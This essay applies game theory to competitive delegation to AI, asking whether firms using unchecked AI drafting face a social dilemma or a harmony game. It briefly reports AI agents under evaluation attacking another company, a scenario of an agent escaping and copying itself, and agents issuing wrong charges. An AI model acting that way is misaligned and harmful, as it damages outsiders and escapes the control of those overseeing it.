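# Is competitive delegation to AI a social dilemma or a harmony game?

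## What separates a social dilemma from a harmony game?

Competitive delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions or do work partly because one's rivals do the same. Firms, states and individuals all do it. Some people consider it a social dilemma, in which each party gains by delegating but all of them end up worse off. Sceptics consider it a harmony game, because they think the user benefits when the AI does what the user wants and bears most of the harm when it fails. Both terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

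Suppose two law firms, A and B, compete for the same clients. Each has to decide whether to submit court filings drafted by an AI system without checking them. A firm that does this delegates. A firm holds back if its lawyers still write the filings, or if they read every AI draft and look up every citation. Each firm is a principal, meaning the party on whose behalf the AI acts. When A gets cheaper or faster, some of B's clients leave, so A's choice changes what B earns.

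Some lawyers who took this risk have been penalized. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI-generated citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Delaware, a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over a brief with invented authorities (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

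From one firm's point of view there are four possible outcomes, and game theorists write the payoff of each as a letter:

- T ("temptation"): I delegate, you hold back.
- R ("reward"): we both hold back.
- P ("punishment"): we both delegate.
- S ("sucker's payoff"): I hold back, you delegate.

The game is symmetric, so the same four letters serve for the other firm. The names are loaded, which will matter shortly.

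### Five games from four numbers

Every game below uses the same four invented payoffs, 4, 3, 1 and 0, which can be read as yearly profit in units of $100,000. The games differ only in which outcome goes with each payoff. Each cell lists A's payoff first. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of choices where neither firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S. Suppose a firm that delegates alone can undercut the other and take most of its clients. If both delegate, neither has a price advantage, fees fall across the town, and both must answer for bad citations.

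| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A earns 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Delegating is therefore A's dominant action, meaning it is best whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both delegate and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both held back.

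The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. In this version, clients pay extra for the town's reputation for careful work, and a firm that delegates alone loses more through sloppy filings than it saves in hours. But once its rival delegates, clients stop paying extra for care, so the firm does better by delegating too.

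| Stag hunt | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which each firm makes a definite choice. Either both hold back or both delegate. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from delegating. These are equal at p = 1/2, so A should delegate if p is lower, even though it would be much better off if both firms held back.

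Snowdrift, also known as chicken or hawk-dove, has the order T > R > S > P. The court tolerates one firm filing unchecked drafts, but if two firms do it, the judge starts throwing filings out. A firm would therefore rather check its drafts if the other firm doesn't.

| Snowdrift | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the pure-strategy equilibria, exactly one firm delegates, and each firm would prefer to be the one that does. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each firm delegates with probability one half and has an expected payoff of 2.

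Now let the penalties for bad filings outweigh the saved hours whatever the rival does. That is harmony:

| Harmony | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding back is dominant, both firms do it, and both get their best result. Nobody has to persuade anybody.

Last, suppose the AI's drafts are about as reliable as a tired associate's and cost almost nothing. The order becomes T > P > R > S, and the game is deadlock:

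| Deadlock | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But both firms now earn 3 where they would have earned 1 by both holding back.

### Deadlock is harmony with the labels swapped

Deadlock looks like a social dilemma only because of how its actions are labelled. The usual matrices call one action "cooperate" and the other "defect". If delegating counts as defection, both firms defect every year, and neither can stop it on its own. If the same actions are called "adopt" and "abstain", each firm does what is best for itself, and this is also best for the two of them, which is the definition of a harmony game.

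Which action to call "cooperative" is a convention, and some authors acknowledge this. To cover every symmetric two-player game, *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) calls "cooperative" whichever action earns less when the two players choose differently. By that rule, delegating is defection in all five matrices above, including the one where both firms should obviously delegate. A forum post, *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses nonsense words for the two actions because swapping the labels doesn't change the analysis. It files Deadlock under "The Abundant Commons", where there is plenty of some resource and each player is always better off taking it.

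Many taxonomies still list deadlock and harmony as two games. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) defines deadlock as T > P > R > S and harmony as R > S > T > P. Its harmony order differs slightly from the matrix above but gives the same dominant action and equilibrium. Listing the games separately has some merit, because they differ in a way that relabelling cannot remove. In deadlock each firm still wishes the other would hold back, since it would then get 4 instead of 3, whereas in harmony each firm is glad that the other acts in its own interest.

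Deadlock also stops being a harmony game if T gets large enough. If T rises from 4 to 7 in the matrix, the firms earn 7 between them when only one delegates and 6 when both do, so the equilibrium no longer gives the highest total. Stark's condition for this is S + T > 2P. Two firms that compete year after year could then gain by taking turns delegating. In a single year, however, no outcome is better for both firms than both delegating.

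### Greed and fear

Greed and fear can each tempt a player to delegate. Greed (T − R) is the gain from delegating when the other player holds back. Fear (P − S) is the loss a player avoids by delegating when the other player delegates too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, which applies the pair to cooperation among organisations, uses both words strictly for differences between payoffs, so a law firm can be subject to fear in this sense even if none of its partners feels afraid.

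| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | both delegate |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 1 | both hold back, or both delegate |
| Snowdrift | 1 | −1 | one delegates |
| Harmony | −1 | −1 | both hold back |
| Deadlock | 3 | 3 | both delegate |

The first three rows match the account in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), in which greed alone drives defection in chicken, fear alone drives it in the stag hunt, and both drive it in the prisoner's dilemma. Deadlock, in the last row, has by far the strongest temptations in the table but is not a dilemma. To show that firms are in a dilemma, one therefore has to show both that they feel strong pressure to delegate and that R is greater than P, i.e. that they would have been better off if neither had delegated.

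The classic definition of a social dilemma, from Robyn Dawes's *Social Dilemmas* (1980), includes both requirements. Each individual earns more by defecting no matter what the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Among symmetric two-player games, only the prisoner's dilemma fits this definition.

Later definitions are looser. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S (so that taking turns cannot beat steady restraint), plus at least one of greed and fear. Stark follows the sociologists Macy and Flache, whose 2002 work counts a game as a dilemma if it has an equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. Both definitions rightly include the stag hunt, where two firms can be stuck earning 1 each when both could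 earn 4.

It is less clear whether snowdrift is a social dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert class it as one alongside the prisoner's dilemma, and Stark puts it among the games whose equilibria are all inefficient. Stark's claim is wrong for the equilibria in which one firm delegates and the other does not, because moving from payoffs of 4 and 1 to 3 and 3 leaves the delegating firm worse off. Only the equilibrium in which both firms decide by coin toss, with an expected payoff of 2 each, is worse for both than mutual restraint. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls snowdrift a weak social dilemma, which seems about right.

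### Externalities, and what Keohane meant by harmony

An externality is a gain or loss from a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix, a firm that switches to delegating gains 1 whatever its rival does (from 3 to 4, or from 0 to 1), and the rival loses 3. In deadlock, the firm gains 3 and the rival loses 1. If both firms switch, each gets its own gain minus the loss the other causes, so each ends up 2 worse off in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 better off in deadlock. So when a firm's gain from delegating is the same whatever its rival does, delegation is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is positive but smaller than the loss that delegating causes the rival.

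Dawes uses the same comparison to reconcile two accounts of self-interest. In Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, each herdsman adds animals to a shared pasture until it is ruined. In Adam Smith's market, the butcher and the baker serve the public by serving themselves. Dawes argues that Hardin was describing a situation with large negative externalities, and Smith one with positive externalities. Hardin had put the total harm from an extra animal at about the same size as the owner's gain, but Dawes shows that the harm has to be larger. If a pasture can feed ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each or eleven of 900 pounds, a herdsman with one bull who adds the eleventh goes from 1,000 pounds of bull to 1,800, a gain of 800. The other nine bulls lose 100 pounds each, or 900 in all, so the total weight of the herd falls by 100 pounds.

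With more than two players, the harm spreads across more people, and each victim notices less of it. In a laboratory game Dawes describes, three people each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip pays its holder $1, while a red chip pays its holder $3 but costs each of the three players $1, including the holder. Switching from blue to red therefore gains the holder $1 and costs each of the other two $1. Everyone gets $1 if all three hold up blue, and nothing if all three hold up red.

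In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane drew a related distinction for relations between states. He defined harmony as a situation in which each actor's policies, pursued without regard for the others, automatically help the others reach their goals. No one's actions damage anyone else, so cooperation is unnecessary. Cooperation in Keohane's sense happens only where interests conflict or might conflict, and where the actors adjust their policies to each other, often through bargaining, promises or threats. If they do not try to adjust, the result is discord. Two law firms in the harmony matrix need no agreement about AI, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they badly need one that somebody enforces.

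Keohane's harmony is stricter than the game theorist's, and deadlock fails it because each firm's delegation takes 1 from the other. Delegation is harmonious in Keohane's sense only if the rival loses nothing or gains. Suppose that each firm's use of the AI helps a shared supplier fix its errors, so that a firm gains 3 by delegating and its rival gains 1. The payoffs could then be P = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and R = 0. If we swap the labels so that delegating counts as cooperating, this becomes the taxonomies' R > S > T > P. People who call competitive delegation "harmony" could mean that it does rivals no harm, or only that it harms them less than it benefits the delegator, which is much easier to defend.

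### One swap changes the game

In a game played once, the order of the payoffs determines the pure-strategy equilibria, and swapping two adjacent payoffs can turn one game into another. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) maps games by these swaps. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, T and R, gives the stag hunt. Swapping the two lowest, P and S, gives snowdrift. Making both swaps gives harmony (Bruns calls this version Concord). Swapping only the middle two, R and P, gives deadlock.

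Small practical details can cause these swaps. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma matrix, the court fines a firm 2 whenever its false citations are discovered. If only a rival that still reads citations will notice them, a firm pays the fine when it delegates alone but not when both firms delegate. T drops from 4 to 2, P stays at 1, and the game is a stag hunt. In the New York case, other lawyers found the false citations. If the judge's own clerks check every filing, P also drops, to −1, and the game is harmony. A fine of one half leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma under either form of enforcement, since T is still 3.5 against an R of 3.

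Repetition can have a similar effect. Bruns, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms, notes that a strategy of cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a stag hunt, because a firm that cheats this year has to consider the consequences next year.

The swap of R and P matters most for the dispute over AI, and it is also the hardest to see from outside. Suppose the AI improves until both firms earn 3.5 when both delegate. P now exceeds R, so the dilemma is gone, but the firms still delegate, just as they did before. To detect the change, an observer would need to know what they would have earned had both held back, and once everyone delegates there may be no firms left to compare them with. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees conflict should consider deadlock before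 puzzling over why the parties failed to realise a shared interest, because they may not have one. Oye's example is an arms race between two states that both prefer racing to arms control.

### Who counts as a player

These verdicts concern only the two firms. The original prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma for the prisoners, but the district attorney is pleased when both confess. Clients might be just as pleased if both law firms defect and their fees collapse. An agreement between the firms to hold back would then be "cooperation" in the textbook sense, but a cartel to their clients. Keohane uses Adam Smith's hostility to guilds to make the same point, that cooperation among some people can be a way to exploit others.

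Delegation can also benefit the firms but leave everyone taken together worse off. In the deadlock matrix, both firms delegate and earn 6 between them, against 2 if both hold back. But delegation may also affect outsiders who have no say in it, such as opposing parties and judges who must chase invented citations. If each delegating firm reduces the outsiders' combined payoff by 3, the total when both delegate is 6 − 6 = 0, so holding back is better overall. The firms are still not in a social dilemma, because neither would prefer that both held back. They therefore have no reason to seek an agreement to hold back and strong reason to resist a rule requiring it.

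Even a single firm may be too large a unit of analysis. Keohane observes that free trade can benefit every country as a whole and still produce discord, because particular industries bear the costs of adjustment and governments respond to those industries. Similarly, a law firm's partners share the profit from delegating drafting to AI, but its junior lawyers lose that work.

It is also hard to add up gains and losses across all these people. Dawes declined to define social dilemmas by the size of externalities for this reason, because it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience against harm to a cyclist's lungs. Dawes's own definition doesn't require this, since each player compares only their own payoffs, but it applies only to the people someone has already chosen to count.

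## What is the sceptical argument, and what does it assume?

On the dilemma view, people have good private reasons to delegate to AI, but acting on them damages something everyone depends on. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player can check the AI's output when the stakes call for it, or accept whatever it produces and get more done. Once most people skip the checks, careful people have to do the same or fall behind, which Hila calls delegation lock-in. Undetected errors then spread through work that everyone uses, and people lose the skill to spot them. Hila assumes the order of the payoffs rather than measuring it, so a sceptic can accept that there is pressure to delegate and still deny that R, the payoff when everyone checks, is greater than P, the payoff when no one does.

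The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. An aligned AI gives its principal what the principal wants.
2. One party's delegation does not harm anyone else.
3. When the AI fails, the delegator suffers the damage, the lost reputation and the legal liability.
4. Delegators foresee these costs and take them into account.

If all four assumptions hold, people delegate exactly when it is worthwhile for society. For example, a law firm that uses AI to sort its own archive saves time if the AI does well and loses time if it misfiles something, and no one outside the firm is affected. The firm's decision, after weighing the savings against the mistakes, is therefore also best for society.

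This argument depends less on whether the AI is aligned than on whether the firm bears and foresees the costs of delegating. Suppose the AI often does something the firm didn't ask for. If the firm bears all the resulting costs and foresees them, it won't delegate, which is also the right choice for society. Misalignment then makes delegation less attractive, but private and social interests still agree. They can diverge even when the AI is aligned, because it can serve the firm at someone else's expense.

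The argument resembles the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under which free competition leads to a Pareto-efficient result if people always want a little more of something, there is a market for everything they care about, nobody is large enough to influence prices, and nobody's choices affect others except through those prices. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to economies in which AI systems choose on people's behalf. It defines an AI's divergence from its principal as D = U − W, where U is the value of an outcome by the AI's own objective and W is the principal's welfare. The extended theorem allows D to differ from zero if the principal's own budget absorbs the cost of the divergence, including any that builds up when the AI passes part of the job to other AIs. Two law firms that share a town's clients are large enough to influence prices, so for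 them the theorem supports the sceptic only by analogy.

### Who holds which part

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the consequences of failure will restrain delegation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect organisations to be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish. Doing so removes bottlenecks but makes the systems harder to understand and control, and they think the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect this check to come mostly from market forces, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", though they also want regulation to help.

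The sceptics want most of the protection to come from outside the model, through audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs, so they don't rely on the AI being aligned. They are much less keen on having a person approve every action. They say that in most situations, either the person approves actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. The second possibility is the same mechanism that worries people who see delegation as a dilemma.

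Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim, so they are not pure harmony theorists. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They say races to the bottom on safety were extremely common in the past, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They argue that these races happened because companies could shift the consequences of poor safety onto others, and because customers and workers struggled to judge safety. They expect such a race to end once regulation makes companies bear those consequences, and they contrast self-driving cars with social media to show how much this depends on the industry. They see less reason for countries to race, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, but they concede that a government might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry wins abroad.

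They give three reasons why their optimism about accidents might fail. The competitive benefits of AI might be so large that the usual patterns no longer hold. A company might be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage before its carelessness puts it out of business. Or an obscure deployer might lose control of an AI agent that escapes and copies itself. In the last two scenarios, the delegator can lose only what it has, and other people bear the rest of the harm.

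In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They don't expect doctors to hand their decisions to ChatGPT, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation stand in the way. But they say that in legal services and scientific research, competition is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed arms races with no ultimate benefit to society. This can happen even if the AI works perfectly. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to write more and better motions, each cancels some of the other's advantage and both have more to read. In these fields, they reject the premise that delegation doesn't harm others.

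The premises about alignment and foresight appear most clearly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online in response to a paper on how people might gradually lose control of society as AI takes over their roles. The author thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well, and that leaders with truthful AI assistants would be warned if they were heading for catastrophe. The author accepts that competition between companies and states can push for harmful policies, but expects the leaders to manage it because they are few and are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where stable cooperation is possible. In Keohane's terms, the author expects cooperation rather than harmony.

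### Can delegators see the costs coming?

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply objects that they look at the most careful adopters, such as hospitals that hold long meetings before buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this use has mostly bypassed the doctors' institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures probably measure different things. The sceptical argument depends on how often doctors act on an AI's answer without checking it, and neither figure measures that.

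The AI Futures Project also doubts that a bad failure drives users away. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions when it returned. A sceptic can answer that reckless adopters will eventually lose money and drop out, but this protects careful competitors only if it happens before the careful ones have lost too many customers.

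*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how often AI agents fail. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, with five attempts at each task. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose rapidly over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could do a task often failed it on another attempt. The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

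This partly supports the claim that careless delegation is bad for business. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. The results on foresight are mixed. The agents' confidence now matches their average success rate more closely, but on the general tasks it is no better than before at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The customer-service errors show that the delegator doesn't always bear the loss. A company loses money when its agent refunds too much, but an overcharge falls on the customer, at least until they complain.

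A delegator needs to know only the average loss from failures, not which tasks will go wrong, but even that average is hard to estimate in advance. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that principals usually have to commit to an AI before they know what problems will arise, and that a more capable AI encounters different problems from the ones its principal would have faced. A law firm that drafts with AI may start accepting cases it used to turn down, and its error rate on the old cases may be a poor guide to its error rate on the new ones.

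Wrong guesses don't in themselves create a social dilemma. If a firm underestimates its losses from delegating and nobody else is affected, it has made an ordinary business mistake and can learn from it. But the firms that delegate first will tend to be the ones that underestimated their losses, so early adoption is weak evidence that delegation is profitable.

### A test with four numbers

This simple model illustrates where the two views differ. Suppose a firm that delegates gains g in saved hours and new clients but expects to lose a from failures. Its delegation also reduces its rival's payoff by r and harms outsiders by x. If both firms hold back, each gets R = 0, and every other payoff is measured relative to that. A firm that delegates alone gets T = g − a. A firm that holds back while its rival delegates gets S = −r. If both delegate, each gets P = g − a − r.

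If the rival holds back, delegating beats holding back when g − a > 0. If the rival delegates, it does so when g − a − r > −r, which is the same condition. So delegating pays:

- each firm, if g > a
- the two firms jointly, if g > a + r
- society, if g > a + r + x.

With more than two competitors, the tests stay the same, except that r becomes the combined loss that one firm's delegation causes its competitors.

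The sceptic thinks these three tests agree, which they do for every value of g exactly when r and x are both zero. If r and x are small and positive, the firm's answer differs from society's only when g lies in the narrow gap between a and a + r + x. The premise that delegation harms nobody rules out losses to others while the AI is working properly. The premise that delegators pay for failures means that a includes the whole cost of a failure. Foresight means the firm knows a.

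The harm from a real failure doesn't always fall entirely within a. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). Any damage to Hugging Face belongs in r or x, however much the incident also harmed OpenAI.

Here are four cases with invented numbers. The last column gives the total change for both firms and all outsiders if both firms delegate.

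| Case | g | a | r | x | T | R | P | S | What the firms do | Total if both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | delegate | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | delegate | −2 |
| Outsiders lose | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | delegate | −1 |
| Too little delegation | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | hold back | 2 |

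In the harmony case, each firm gains 1 by delegating, and the other firm's payoff doesn't change. The law firm sorting its archive is like this.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same g and a, so the firms make the same choice as before. But now each takes 2 from the other, perhaps by winning away clients who would have paid full fees. Both firms end up at −1, although they could have stayed at 0.

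In the case where outsiders lose, each firm ends up 0.5 better off than if neither had delegated, even after the harm from its rival. Outsiders lose 1 for each firm that delegates, so they lose 2 in total while the firms gain 1. A sceptic who asked only the two firms would conclude that the outcome was good.

In the last case, a firm would lose 1 by delegating, so neither does. But each firm's delegation would be worth 2 to the other, perhaps because a shared supplier learns from it, so each would gain 1 if both delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which delegating is the cooperative act, and a campaign for more caution would make it worse. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) found something similar in a negotiation experiment. People who let an AI negotiate for them earned an average surplus of 0.201, compared with 0.218 for unassisted people in the same games, and the delegators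 also had the discomfort of giving up control.

Outsiders' gains can also offset a rival's losses. Suppose a firm's lower fees take 2 from its rival and give 2 to clients, so that r = 2 and x = −2. With g = 3 and a = 2, the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma, which the sceptic denies, but society gains 1 from each firm that delegates, as the sceptic claims.

r and x also don't have to be tiny for a firm to choose well. If g were 10 in the case where outsiders lose, each firm's delegation would add 6.5 in total, so the harm to others would be no reason to stop it. A sceptic could therefore admit real harms and still defend any use of AI whose gain is large enough.

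That defence is weaker when the choice is how much to check the AI. Suppose it costs a firm $500 to check the citations in a filing, and one unchecked filing in ten contains a serious error. If an error costs the firm $4,000, its average loss from not checking is $400, so it saves $100 by skipping the check. But if the error also costs the court and the other side $4,000 between them, the average loss to everyone is $800, and the check was worth paying for. The firm may therefore be right to use AI and still check too little, because it will skip any check that costs more than its own expected loss, even if the check costs less than the expected loss to everyone.

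The model can't produce a stag hunt, which needs negative greed (T − R) and positive fear (P − S). In the model the two are always equal, because a firm gains g − a by delegating regardless of what its rival does. A stag hunt would require g to rise or a to fall when the rival delegates. Hila includes an effect of this kind, a bonus for delegating that grows with the number of people who already do it. If the bonus is large enough, delegation lock-in may be a stag hunt, although Hila calls it a prisoner's dilemma. A sceptic could then be right that no firm gains by delegating first, but firms could still get stuck with delegation once enough of them had started.

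## If every AI serves its own principal, can the principals still end up worse off?

Suppose each law firm in the prisoner's dilemma buys an AI office manager, which decides whether anyone checks the citations in a filing. Each firm tells its AI to earn the firm as much as possible. The AI has no other goal and makes no calculation errors, so it is as aligned with the firm as the sceptic could ask.

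Firm A's AI faces the same choice the partners faced, and skipping the checks is still the dominant action, so the AI skips them. B's AI does the same, and each firm earns 1 when both could have earned 3. Neither AI disobeyed its firm. If A's AI had run the checks on its own initiative, A would have earned 0 and might well have replaced it.

Alignment prevents losses caused by an AI pursuing something its principal doesn't want, but it doesn't prevent losses that come from the principals' own goals, and here it leaves the game unchanged.

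Both firms would earn more if their AIs were less loyal. An AI that maximised the firms' combined profit would hold back regardless of what the other AI did, because combined profit would be 6 rather than 4 if the other held back, and 4 rather than 2 if it didn't. If both firms used such an AI, each would earn 3. But a firm that used one against a rival with a loyal AI would earn 0, while the rival would earn 4. The firms therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose which AI to buy.

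### Control and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study situations like this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent (here, an AI) that makes all the moves. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents' goals and another for the principals' goals. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal would like. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents serve their principals but work badly together.

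In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces the value to each by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. If a passenger prefers the beachfront and the car takes the autobahn, that is a control failure. Now suppose each car's payoffs match its passenger's preferences exactly. The autobahn is best for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beachfront, they would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4.

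This cooperation failure isn't a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, because the car on the beachfront would be worse off than before. The cars could still recover the loss by taking turns, or by having one passenger pay the other to take the slow road.

Sourbut and colleagues split each kind of failure into a problem of alignment and a problem of capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

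- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. The researchers rescale both sets of payoffs so that units don't matter, take the distance between them, and subtract half of it from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences 0.
- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent scores 1 if it gets the best result available to it, and 0 if it gets the worst.
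- Collective alignment is how closely the players' preferences match each other's. It depends on how far each player's preferences are from those of an imaginary player who cares only about the total.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents manage to close, whether by promises, communication or any other means.

The two office managers score 1 on both individual alignment and individual capability. Their collective capability is 0 because they reach the only equilibrium and do no better than that. Their collective alignment is about 0.11, using the same scaling as the paper's experiments.

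A low score like that last one is not evidence of a dilemma, because the measure compares only how much the players like each outcome and ignores which actions lead to it. The deadlock matrix also scores 0.11, although both firms there are better off delegating.

High collective alignment doesn't rule out a social dilemma either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, as the number of available actions grows, collective alignment can approach 1 while the only equilibrium wastes nearly all the available value. The traveller's dilemma from game theory is an example. In a version with two law firms, each firm chooses a level of checking from 2 to 100. Clients judge both firms by the sloppier one, so each earns an amount equal to the lower level. The sloppier firm also takes 2 from the other because it works faster. If both choose 100, each earns 100. But a firm that drops to 99 earns 101, its rival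 then does better by dropping to 98, and so on down to 2, where each earns 2. Collective alignment in this game is about 0.9 because the firms agree almost entirely on which outcomes are good.

A game with only two actions can produce a loss nearly as large. If T = 101, R = 100, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so two faithful AIs earn their firms 1 each instead of 100, a loss equal to 98% of the range of payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this share can get arbitrarily close to 100%, even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable.

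### A ceiling on the loss

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose on average, compared with the best average payoff they could have had. In simplified notation:

loss ≤ M + r × [E + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + C

M depends on how misaligned the agents are with their principals, and is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned. E is the loss from agents' individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, w* is the best average payoff the agents could reach, and w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. C corrects for agents that give the principals the wrong relative weights.

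For the two law firms, M, E and C are all zero, r is 1 and CC is 0. The ceiling is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, and each firm loses exactly that much. Further work on alignment could not reduce this loss, since M is already zero.

The correction C matters once the AIs cooperate. Suppose B's AI counts each unit of B's profit as ten. It still ranks every outcome as B does, so by this measure it is perfectly aligned. But if the two AIs maximise the sum of their own payoffs, they will have A check its filings while B skips the checks, because 0 + 40 is more than the 3 + 30 they would get if both firms checked. Firm A then earns 0, less than the 1 it would have earned without cooperation. Before A lets its AI cooperate, it should find out whether the AIs will maximise the firms' total profit or the total of their own payoffs.

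To test the theorem, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and averaged the principals' payoffs over 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the ceiling on losses was further above the actual losses. In a separate test on 100 games, alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from limited observations.

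These experiments check the mathematics, but because their payoffs are random, they can't show how often real competitors face a prisoner's dilemma. The model also starts after the principals have delegated everything, so it leaves out the decision of whether to delegate.

### Could the AIs negotiate a way out?

A good human office manager would probably ring up the other firm instead of skipping the checks and letting both firms lose money. A sceptic can reasonably expect a capable, faithful AI to do the same. Sourbut and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they say that defecting is the only option in a true prisoner's dilemma, but that agents better at cooperating wouldn't have been in one to begin with.

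An AI could warn the partners that both firms are heading for a payoff of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the warning alone wouldn't change their decision, because even if they believed it, they would still earn more by skipping the checks. It might be enough in the stag hunt, where, with the payoffs used earlier, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Advisers who can credibly tell each other their firms' plans could therefore move both firms to the better equilibrium.

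For the prisoner's dilemma, the AIs need a deal that changes the payoffs. Suppose they draft a contract that requires both firms to check every filing and fines a firm 2 if it doesn't. The contract takes effect only if both sign. It then has the same effect as the court's fine when clerks check every filing, so checking is dominant and each firm earns 3. If either firm refuses to sign, each earns 1, as before. Neither firm can lose by signing, so two faithful AIs would sign.

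This depends on someone catching the cheating. If they catch it less than half the time, the expected fine is below 1 and cheating is again the better choice.

The AIs also have to agree on terms. The contract raises the firms' combined earnings from 2 to 6, a gain of 4 that they need not divide equally. Suppose each AI can either insist on 3 of the 4 or be flexible. Two flexible AIs split the gain 2 and 2. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both insist, there is no deal and neither gains anything. This is a snowdrift game, and in its mixed equilibrium each AI insists half the time. Talks therefore fail one time in four, even though each AI is bargaining as well as it can for its own firm.

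Even so, each firm ends up with 2.5 on average, compared with 1 if the AIs never negotiate and 3 if they always succeed. On these numbers, imperfect bargaining recovers three quarters of the loss.

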